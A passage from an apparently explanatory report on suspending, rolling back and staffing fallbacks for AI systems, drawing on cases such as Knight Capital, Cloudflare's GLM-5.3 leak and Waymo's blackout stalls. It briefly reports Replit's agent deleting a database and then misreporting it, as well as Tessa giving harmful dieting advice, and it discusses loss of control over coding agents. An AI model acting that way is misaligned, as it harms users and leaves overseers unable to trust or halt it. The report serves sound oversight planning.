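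After the switch, the insurer should test the live system on a large enough set of examples of the original harm. Giga tested its repair by replaying 44,986 replies from real conversations. The original model leaked its reasoning in 111 of them and the repaired model in none, so the repaired model's true leak rate is probably below one in 15,000 replies for conversations of that kind. A test on 100 replies would have been nearly useless, because even the unrepaired model had a 78 percent chance of passing it.

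Customers who built something on the new version also need to know that it has been withdrawn. If a broker's software relies on the reason code that the new version gives with each refusal, it may stop working when the code disappears. The insurer should warn the broker before the switch if the harm is not too urgent to allow the delay, and otherwise at the same time as the switch. The message should state exactly when the faulty version was running, so that the broker can check what it received.

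### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it installed software incorrectly and then made the problem worse with a partial rollback. The trading was automated but didn't involve an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss back nine years (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

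Knight's order router split customers' orders into many smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003 the company stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. After that, if anything activated the function, it would send orders without stopping.

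In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused that function's feature flag. On 27 July, Knight began installing the code in stages on its eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

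Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But those servers still had the old code, and customers' orders still arrived with the flag set. The flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

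The engineers' guess was reasonable, since a fault that appears on the first day of new code usually comes from that code. But they removed the code while still using the flag with its new meaning. They could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the router, then compared the eight servers to find the one that differed. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when technical staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC did not say when the engineers removed the code, so the share of the loss caused by the rollback is unknown. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, and at that rate an operator should suspend the system before trying a rollback.

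### The GLM-5.3 leak

Cloudflare also runs AI models on its own computers and rents them out through a service called Workers AI. On 27 August 2026 it added GLM-5.3, an openly released model from Z.ai. Over the next two weeks, 155 of the model's responses contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the model.

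A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it calculates numbers that it will need again while writing the answer, and stores them in the KV cache. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov explain in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that Cloudflare can use its hardware more efficiently by dividing this work between two sets of servers. One set reads the prompt and fills the cache, then the other receives the cache and writes the answer. The servers do not wipe this memory between requests, because overwriting it is faster. Other programs of this kind commonly do the same.

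Cloudflare allowed prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the servers that read them had room for only 681,280. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that the company knew this before the launch and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang marked them as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder, but a later check tested only whether the request had finished, so the request went ahead. The first server wrote a single page of memory, and the second read all the pages reserved for the full prompt. The unwritten pages still held leftover data from other customers' requests, and the model wrote a fluent answer from it.

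Cloudflare's tests before launch had checked whether the model responded and how fast, but not whether its answers were correct. Every leaked response returned a success code. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, but described it as nonsensical output, so nobody had treated it as a leak. Security researcher Gadi Evron told Cloudflare about the leak late on 8 September. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the company declared an incident on 9 September, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from customers at 14:00 UTC. It corrected the memory setting, installed a repaired version of SGLang and restored the model at 19:40.

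Changing the model's weights would not have fixed this, because an earlier or retrained GLM-5.3 of the same size would have leaked in the same way on the same servers. Cloudflare also had no safe configuration of this model to return to, because the memory had been too small since launch. It could either suspend the model and repair the fault, or restrict the model's use. A cap of 681,280 tokens would have prevented all 155 leaks without interrupting service for people who sent shorter prompts. But Cloudflare could be confident in that cap only once it understood the cause, and customers' private text was at stake, so a full suspension of less than six hours seems reasonable.

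The reading servers now have room for about 2.04 million tokens, and Cloudflare compares the memory with the permitted length before it installs a model. Cornelißen advises anyone who runs SGLang to repeat that comparison after changing the weights, their compression or how work is split between machines, because each can alter how much memory is left for prompts. An operator that rolls back to older weights could therefore create the mismatch that started this leak.

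Cloudflare told its customers very little on the day. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) records a status notice that reported increased errors with GLM-5.3 and did not mention other people's data. Cloudflare published its full account on 26 October, together with one from SGLang's developers. Waiting gave them time to release repaired software before describing the bug to potential attackers. That is a good reason to keep the mechanism secret for a while, but it does not justify hiding the leak from the people whose text was exposed. Digital Matters points out that Cloudflare did not say whether it had contacted them.

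### Old faults and missing versions

An earlier version lacks every repair the operator has made since. Knight's engineers brought back a fault from 2005, and SGLang's users could easily do something similar. Cornelißen reports that Cloudflare recommends SGLang 0.5.22, from 19 October 2026, or a newer version, and that the developers are not adding the repairs to older branches. A company that returns to the version it used in August because the new one is slow will also bring back the conditions for a leak if it splits the work between servers as Cloudflare does.

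The insurer can guard against this by keeping a list of known faults for each version and checking it before a rollback. If the old version has a serious fault, engineers can add the missing fix to it. The patched version is a new combination of parts, so it needs testing like any other release. Sending only the storm claims to the old version would also limit the damage from its other faults.

A deployer that rents its model can also lose the old version at short notice. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o, which would be too little time for a business to choose and test a replacement for anything important. Before each upgrade, the insurer should ask its provider when it will withdraw the previous version, because the insurer can't roll back after that date. It should also request a specific dated version where the provider offers one, since a general model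 name may refer to the newest version.

An insurer that runs its own copy of an openly released model avoids this problem, but it has to maintain the software that runs the model. If it had been running GLM-5.3 on SGLang, with the work split between servers, it would have had to find and install the October fixes without Cloudflare's help.

### Stopping an agent in mid-task

An agent carries out a task as a series of actions, so a stop can leave the task half done. Suppose the insurer's system also acts on its decisions. For each claim, it updates the record, sends any payment, books a repair and writes to the customer, which takes eight minutes. At 9,000 claims a day, about 50 are in progress at any moment. A stop could leave some of those customers with a payment but no letter, or with a letter promising a repair that nobody has booked.

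Halting the model's output prevents new commands but does not recall those already sent. SGLang's developers found a version of this problem in their own software. Cornelißen explains that if a request stops while one server is still sending data to another, the late data can end up in a different customer's request. The fault had been present in standard configurations since early 2025. Because the cancellation itself caused the damage, a test of a stop control should also check what happens to work already under way.

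The insurer therefore needs to block the agent's access to its tools, as well as block the model. It should revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it use the payment system and customer records. Staff need a list of all these credentials, because some keys keep working until they expire and the agent may have passed others to helper programs or scheduled jobs. Staff also need an account separate from the agent's so that they can still reverse its payments.

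Whether to let the current action finish depends on what the agent is doing. If it is halfway through recording a valid payment, giving it a few more seconds will leave the accounts more orderly. If it is deleting files, staff should stop it at once, even if that leaves a mess.

Staff then have to find out what the agent did. The best source is a log in which the software records each action before the agent takes it and the result afterwards. If an entry has no result, the action may or may not have happened, so staff can check those entries first. The agent's own account is weak evidence. Replit's agent, for example, gave a false report about the database it had deleted. A single reviewer could check all 50 unfinished claims in little more than a day.

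| What the agent did | What staff can do about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a claim's status | Restore the old status | Anything another system did in the meantime |
| Sent a payment | Ask for the money back | Delay, and money the customer has spent |
| Booked a repair | Cancel it | The garage's cancellation fee |
| Deleted a document | Restore it from a backup | A permanent loss if there is no backup |
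| Told a customer that a claim had failed | Send a correction | The distress, and anything the customer did because of it |
| Sent a medical file to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger's knowledge of it |

Only the change of status is close to a true undo. The refund and the cancelled repair are compensation: new actions that offset the old ones. Database engineers have long paired each step of a lengthy task with a compensating step, an arrangement they call a saga. If the task fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The insurer would cancel the repair before reclaiming the money for it, so that the garage does not start work that nobody will pay for. If a compensating step fails, for example because the customer's account has closed, a person has to deal with it.

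Checkpoints are saved copies of an agent's work that let it carry on after an interruption. Cloudflare's *AI Changelog* describes a tool that preserves an agent's work through a crash or restart. But software that revives interrupted agents could also revive one that staff have just switched off, unless the stop also cancels the saved task.

A checkpoint restores the agent's records but not the outside world. If the insurer resumes an agent from a checkpoint made just before a payment, the agent may pay again. Giving each payment a unique number prevents this if the payment system rejects any number it has already received. The checkpoint should also predate the agent's first known error, so that the agent does not resume with that error in its records.

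Some agents act too fast for people to stop them in time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how a generic AI company might oversee coding agents that work on its own software. They count control as lost when people can no longer restrict, check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, an otherwise sound control can fail because it acts too late. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents work. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

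Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents they used identify someone who can widen an AI system's use but nobody who can narrow it. Real companies may have such a person without saying so publicly, and the study also used a simplified company. The insurer can fill this role by giving the claims manager on duty the power to reduce the agent's permissions as well as to stop it.

The insurer can also make fewer actions irreversible by holding every letter and payment for an hour before sending it. About 375 decisions would then be waiting at any time, and staff could cancel them without any customer noticing. Few customers will mind waiting an extra hour for their money on an ordinary claim, but the insurer should exempt urgent medical claims. The hold would give staff time to catch an agent that suddenly began to pay every claim twice. It would do little about the storm claims,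 because the insurer could take days or weeks to notice that fault.

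## Staffing the human fallback

If the insurer switches off its whole claims system, 10,000 claims still arrive each day and its 25 reviewers still decide 1,000. The other 9,000 join a backlog, which reaches 45,000 after five days. Turning the system back on keeps the backlog from growing but doesn't shrink it. Suppose the insurer has promised the waiting customers that a person will decide their cases, so the AI resumes new claims only and five extra reviewers work through the backlog. At 40 claims each, they clear 200 a day and need 225 working days, or 45 weeks, and each further day of suspension would have added nine weeks.

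The insurer could clear the backlog much faster by using the restored system, which would need only five days if it can handle twice its usual load. But customers who have already waited, and perhaps complained, may object to getting a decision from the same system. It is better to keep the backlog small from the start, which requires deciding before launch who will review claims by hand and which claims don't need human review.

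### Why waiting times rise so sharply

Queues get slow well before the work exceeds what the staff can do. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one person handles cases that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and

average time in the system = average service time / (1 − utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of working time that the person is busy, and the time in the system includes both the wait and the work. A reviewer who can decide 40 claims in an eight-hour day takes 12 minutes over each. At 80 percent utilisation, or 32 claims a day, the average claim spends an hour in the system. Six more claims a day raise utilisation to 95 percent and the average time in the system to four hours.

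This happens because a reviewer can catch up only in time that would otherwise be idle. A reviewer has 96 idle minutes a day at 80 percent utilisation and 24 at 95 percent. A difficult claim that takes 48 minutes longer than usual uses up half a day's idle time at 80 percent utilisation. At 95 percent it uses up two days' idle time, and by then another difficult claim has probably arrived.

Claims wait less with a team than with one reviewer if everyone takes the next claim from a shared queue, so the insurer should not give each reviewer a separate pile. With 25 reviewers and otherwise the same assumptions, a claim waits about half a minute for a free reviewer at 80 percent utilisation and about seven minutes at 95 percent. But when claims arrive faster than the team can decide them, the formula no longer applies and the queue grows for as long as that continues. A full suspension puts the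 insurer's reviewers far past that point, so no arrangement of the queue can prevent a backlog.

### What people decide and what happens to the rest

The insurer first has to choose which claims people see. Having reviewers sort the claims would take up time they need for deciding them. Even at one minute each, sorting 10,000 claims would occupy 21 reviewers all day. Ordinary software can sort them by facts on the form, such as the type of claim, the amount, and whether the customer is without a home, a car or medical treatment. The software should not use a priority score from the system that the insurer has just switched off.

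A useful rule from queueing theory is to divide the harm caused by a day's delay by the minutes needed to review the case, and take the cases with the highest result first. If a day's delay costs a patient $200 and the claim takes 24 minutes to review, a reviewer prevents about $8 of harm per minute. A car claim that costs its owner $30 a day and takes six minutes comes second, at $5. A complicated business claim that costs $100 a day but takes an hour comes last, at less than $2. In a growing queue, the last group might never reach a reviewer, so the insurer also needs to move up any claim that has waited too long.

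Simple rules can settle many of the others. Suppose that 500 of the day's 10,000 claims are urgent and 6,000 are for less than $1,000. The insurer could pay every small claim if the policy is valid and the customer has made no other claim that year. If it would normally have refused 5 percent of these claims, at an average of $300 each, the rule costs it $90,000 a day.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how long the stop lasts. The rule removes two-thirds of the claims that would otherwise wait. If it removes two-thirds of the cost of being without the system too, it saves about $67,000 in a one-day stop, which is less than the rule costs, and about $127,000 a day in a ten-day stop, when the growing backlog raises the average cost to $190,000 a day. The insurer should also keep the $1,000 limit secret and check a random sample of the payments, or some customers will soon notice that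 claims for $990 always succeed.

That leaves 4,000 claims a day for 25 people. They can decide the 500 urgent ones and 500 others, so 3,000 need a safe default. The best default is usually the outcome that is easiest to correct if it is wrong. For most claims, this means delaying the decision, sending the customer a letter with an honest date for it, and perhaps making a part payment to customers in difficulty. Refusing the claims would clear the queue, but some customers with valid claims would give up. A bank without its fraud-detection system might let small payments through and hold large ones.

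Some cases have no safe default. An urgent medical claim can't safely wait a month, and approving all such claims automatically could pay for dangerous treatment. The number of cases with no safe default determines the minimum staff. The insurer's 500 urgent claims need 13 reviewers every day, including weekends, in addition to any reviewers for less urgent claims such as broken windscreens.

### Reserve staff and what they need

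The insurer can also train reserve staff, such as former reviewers who now work in other departments. They will be slower than people who do the job every day, but if 50 of them each decide 20 claims a day, they will double the number of claims that people decide.

| What the insurer has prepared | Claims left waiting each day | Backlog after five days | Working days for five extra reviewers to clear it |
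|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,000 | 45,000 | 225 |
| A rule that pays small claims | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75 |
| The rule and 50 reserve staff | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

If the reserve staff stay on after the system resumes, they and the five extra reviewers clear 1,200 claims a day and finish in nine working days. To keep in practice, each of the 50 reserve staff needs one day of real claims work every three months. That adds up to 200 working days a year, which is less than one full-time employee works. A suspension is more disruptive, because all 50 leave their usual work. The insurer should not take them from the complaints department, because complaints will rise at the same time.

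Reserve staff need working accounts, a current guide to the policies, written authority to pay or refuse up to a set amount, and access to the evidence itself. A reviewer who works alongside an AI system may be used to seeing its claim summary, damage estimate and warning of possible fraud. When the system stops, the reviewer has to find the same facts in the photographs, the policy and the customer's letters. If this takes 18 minutes a claim instead of the 12 assumed in the plan, the 25 reviewers will decide about 670 claims a day instead of 1,000, and all the plan's figures will be too optimistic.

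Summaries and scores that the faulty version wrote before the stop may still be on the screen. If the fault affected them, they are worse than no outputs at all, because a tired reviewer may repeat their errors in a manual decision. The insurer should hide them during a suspension but keep them on file for the later investigation. It can measure how much its staff depend on such outputs by hiding them for an afternoon and timing the work. People who have relied on a system for years may also have lost some of the skill they need, and no staffing plan can restore it at short notice.

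### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from one of the company's remote assistants that it can cross, and waits where it is for the answer. The assistants give advice, which the car can reject, but do not drive the cars.

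The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and gave the times of the main events. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, adds the messages that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent to Waymo's co-chief executive.

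| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie writes that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
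| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| Before 7 p.m. | The blockages that Lurie reported are clear, by Waymo's account |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off. Its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to fetch or move it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays and stops unrelated to dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be a count of stops rather than cars, since some cars stopped more than once.

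Most of the stops may have done little harm, but according to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city also had trouble reporting the blockages. Its emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had delayed the cars. An operator should keep some staff exclusively for emergency calls, because those calls will increase when other staff are busiest. California now requires companies like Waymo to respond to first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations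 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### When to have stopped, and how many people it would have taken

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. He argued that Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

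At the hearing, Waymo said it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Passengers needed the cars because parts of the city's rail network had also shut down. But Waymo could have refused new rides while it finished the trips in progress. Its filing suggests that it could have done so at 3 p.m., when it was already recalling cars and the assistants were still answering promptly. By 5:55 p.m., a car returning to the depot had to cross the same dark signals and might need help from the same overworked staff. Suspending a service stops new work from arriving, but finishing the work already under way can take a lot of human help.

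Waymo did not publish the number of assistants on duty that evening. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty at any time worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). City supervisors objected that some assistants work in the Philippines. Distance makes it harder for them to judge a local street, but a blackout in San Francisco cannot stop them from working.

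The ratio alone cannot show whether 70 people are enough, because that depends on how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies he questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. If half of the 7,000 crossings fell in the hour before the suspension, and each needed one minute of an assistant's time, they would have kept roughly 58 people busy. That is 83 percent of a team of 70, before counting requests from cars elsewhere. If each answer took 75 seconds, the crossings alone would have needed 73 people, and the queue would have grown until the requests stopped.

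Poor management of the queue may have made things worse. Soon after the blackout, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered several explanations, including lost mobile connections and cars that rejected the advice they received. Smith also raised the possibility that Waymo had no good way to rank and assign requests once there were too many, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Some stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so answering requests in order of arrival could mean helping a car that was still blocked by another. Waymo's own account supports the backlog explanation. The company later told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems, which suggests that it lacked an adequate one in December.

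### A shared cause makes everyone ask at once

Operators who plan from ordinary days can easily underestimate the staff they need. Suppose each of Waymo's 829 cars needs a person's attention 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average about eight cars need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of about three, so a team of 17 would almost always be enough. If a blackout then raises the figure to 10 percent for every car, about 83 need help at once, and the team is about a fifth of the size needed. The operator would have had no warning of this from years of good service with 17 assistants, because the cars had never had the same problem at the same time.

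A safe default can also fail when many units use it at once. A car that waits for a few minutes at a quiet junction is a nuisance, but dozens waiting on the main roads can trap an ambulance. Smith has argued that a car should not qualify for the higher of two grades of automation if it merely pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. The operator should ask what would happen if every unit used its default at the same time. Each of the insurer's 3,000 waiting customers a day may manage without their money for a week, but a town where every damaged shop is waiting may not.

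Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, want companies to prove they can handle large failures before their fleets grow beyond a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to ensure companies have backup remote staff. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without requesting permission.

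Waymo's main changes follow Riggs's approach. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, and its cars there no longer need to consult an assistant at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests to assistants sets off an internal alert, so the company can act sooner. Waymo has trained its hotline staff further, but it would not tell the city when it would have more people.

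Removing an unnecessary question costs less than hiring someone to answer it. If the insurer's reviewers agree with the AI system on nearly every claim of one type that it refers to them, they could stop checking that type in an emergency and work on others. But the check may exist to catch the rare claims on which they disagree. Similarly, a car that crosses a dark junction without waiting for confirmation may block fewer ambulances but cause more collisions, and Waymo has not published the figures needed to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

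A change that addresses one cause also does little about other causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes again, this time among the crowds and heavy traffic around a fireworks show. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie blamed the cars for "bringing traffic to a standstill". Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. Waymo replied that it had successfully served several of the city's other big events. Nobody has published whether the assistants fell behind that night, but the instructions for dark signals could not have helped with a crowd.

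The insurer faces a similar problem in a storm. The storm brings more claims than usual, triggers the fault in the AI system, and may keep some reviewers at home. Reserve staff in another region would help cover for the absent reviewers. A failure at an AI model supplier can affect a whole industry because, as Shelby points out, many firms rely on the same few suppliers. If those firms all plan to call the same agency for temporary staff, most of them will not get the staff they are counting on.

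### Fallbacks that had already gone

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years, with a few paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. NPR reported that nearly 70,000 people and families used it in 2022, or about 190 a day. In March 2023, NEDA told staff it would close the helpline. It said volunteers were hearing from more people in crisis than the service could safely handle. NEDA continued to offer Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders.

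At the end of May, as the helpline was shutting, an activist published Tessa's replies to her. The chatbot had advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned and to weigh herself every week, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa within about a day. That decision was right and easy to carry out, but it left users with neither the chatbot nor the helpline. NEDA maintained that Tessa had never been a replacement for the helpline. Even so, the helpline's volunteers, whom the charity had just let go, were the obvious people to send Tessa's users to.

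In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut more than 40 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant. The assistant could not keep up with customers' requests, calls to staff rose, and the bank reversed the cuts that August. The bank admitted that it had not properly considered how many people it needed, according to tportal, a Croatian news site that cites Australia's public broadcaster. The Finance Sector Union, which represented the staff, said the bank had been offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls.

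The bank discovered that it had too few people without suspending its assistant. Its staff cuts were safe only if calls fell about as much as it expected, but calls rose. A call centre that is 80 percent busy and loses a sixth of its staff becomes 96 percent busy if the number of calls stays the same. In the simplest queue model, the average call then takes five times as long, including the wait.

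The bank could still reverse its decision because the staff knew the work and many had not yet left. NEDA would have had to recruit and train volunteers again while people with eating disorders waited. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, which tportal also reports, 32 percent of US hiring managers had cut a job because of AI and later hired someone for the same or a very similar one. Rehiring may correct a mistaken job cut, but it takes weeks or months, and an operator that has just found a dangerous fault needs people that day. An operator should therefore keep its old team until the AI system has been through at least one busy season, and then reduce the team only to the size its fallback plan requires.

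### How long the operator can afford to stop

Shelby argues that a fallback without resources is not a control, and this applies to human staff. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as protection only if the firm has the staff, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of what is written in the firm's risk register.

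In one of his examples, an invented financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions and keeps a contact centre large enough to take over. The assistant works well and the centre looks expensive, so managers shrink the centre a little each year. Eventually it can no longer take over, although nobody has decided to give up the fallback and the written plan hasn't changed. The Commonwealth Bank came close to doing the same thing in one step.

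Shelby's remedy comes from the rules for British financial firms, which must set in advance the longest disruption they could tolerate to each important service and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. He wants firms to do the same for AI systems by defining how long a service could run without the AI and regularly switching to the fallback to test it. He has not tried the method on real firms, but the insurer can see what it involves with a short calculation.

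Suppose the insurer decides that no ordinary claim should wait more than 20 working days. The last claim to arrive before the AI resumes has the whole backlog in front of it, so

longest tolerable stop = claims cleared per day afterwards × longest tolerable wait / claims left waiting per day of the stop.

With the payment rule, the reserve staff and the five extra reviewers, this is 1,200 × 20 / 2,000, or 12 days. With only the five extra reviewers and no rule, it is 200 × 20 / 9,000, or less than half a day. An unprepared insurer that switched its system off in the morning would have broken its promise by the afternoon. An insurer that knows this in advance can hire more people, widen the payment rule, or prepare a narrower stop that leaves most claims with the AI.

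The answer depends on the staffing figures, so the insurer has to test them. It could call in all 50 reserve staff without warning on an ordinary day and give them 1,000 of the AI system's claims with its outputs hidden. This would show how many claims they can decide in a day and identify anyone whose password has expired. If 35 of them turn up and decide 15 claims each, the reserve can handle 525 claims a day, not 1,000, and the longest tolerable stop falls from 12 days to less than six.

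An exercise should include the outsiders who will be affected. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman suggests that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. If someone from the fire department had to report a blocked street during such a drill, Waymo would learn how long its hotline takes to answer when hundreds of cars need help. The insurer could ask a few brokers to chase urgent claims while the reserve staff are working. It should repeat the exercise whenever it cuts staff or gives the AI system more claims, since either change can shorten the time it can keep the system off.

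## How well people decide when they take over

The insurer's plans assume that people get 3 percent of claims wrong. The true figure may be much higher, and it depends on what the insurer asks its reviewers to do. They can decide each claim from the evidence with the AI system off, or they can approve or reject the system's decision. Reviewers who check the system's decisions are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite conflicting evidence. After years of relying on a machine, reviewers who decide alone may have lost some of their skill through disuse, which is called deskilling. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades but have far less evidence on deskilling by AI.

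### Call screeners with a faulty risk score

Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the model put a child's risk of removal from home in its top three bands, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

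A fault then fed the model wrong data, often zeros where a family had a record, so some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with a mandatory flag, and still investigated 57 percent when the flag was false.

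Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose risk the model had underestimated, and around 30 percent of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the underestimated group, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. These case openings are better evidence of the screeners' judgment than the corrected scores, which come from the same model. But nobody knows what investigations of the dismissed reports would have found.

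The 57 percent figure probably overstates how gullible the screeners were. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a report that was scored just above the cutoff when it belonged just below may still have deserved an investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which the fault had not altered. They think it also helped that the screeners had learned to judge reports before the model existed. The study used past decisions, so it could not test either explanation, and it does not show whether screeners hired later would have done as well.

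Reviewers can also correct individual errors without finding the fault that causes them. The researchers suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. An operator that hopes to learn of faults from its reviewers should have someone study their reversals together. For example, one reversed storm claim looks like an ordinary mistake, but 40 in a week from the same region point to a fault.

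### Why people approve bad decisions

Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a warning that other evidence contradicts. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews many examples. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

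American judges often overrule risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So people who can overrule a machine do not necessarily do so in the right cases.

Green cites disappointing results for two seemingly obvious remedies, explanations and training. In several experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation was unrelated to how the algorithm worked. This is especially worrying with language models, which can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine.

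Working conditions may matter more. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to rely too much on a machine when tasks are complex or time is short, and less likely to when they must answer to others for their decisions. People who repeatedly see a machine make the same mistake rely on it less, sometimes even when it is more accurate than they are. The insurer's reviewers might therefore approve too many decisions before they hear of the storm fault, and reject too many sound ones after the rollback.

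The insurer can roughly estimate how many errors automation bias would cause. The faulty system gets 93 of the 300 northern storm claims wrong. Suppose reviewers who see its decisions let 57 percent of the wrong ones through, as the screeners did with false flags, and wrongly reverse 3 percent of the right ones. That leaves 53 of the system's errors and adds six new ones, for a total of 59. If the same reviewers decided the claims without seeing the system's answers, and got 3 percent wrong, they would make nine errors. The 57 percent figure may not apply to insurance, but deciding from scratch would still produce fewer errors until the reviewers' own error rate reached about 20 percent.

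Approval also saves less work than it seems to, because a reviewer can approve a claim faster than decide it only by examining it less thoroughly. If the insurer asked its 25 reviewers to approve all 10,000 claims, they would have 72 seconds for each instead of 12 minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such oversight turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

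### Whether a human check makes a bad system acceptable

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies fail to protect people and also do harm. Officials and the public accept a flawed system because they believe a person will catch its mistakes. When the person misses one, the blame falls on a front-line worker rather than on the managers who chose the system.

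One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but let judges consult it in sentencing because they could use their own discretion. Green doesn't consider this discretion a safeguard, because people are bad at judging when a score is wrong. He thinks officials who trust an algorithm only if people often overrule it should improve it or stop using it.

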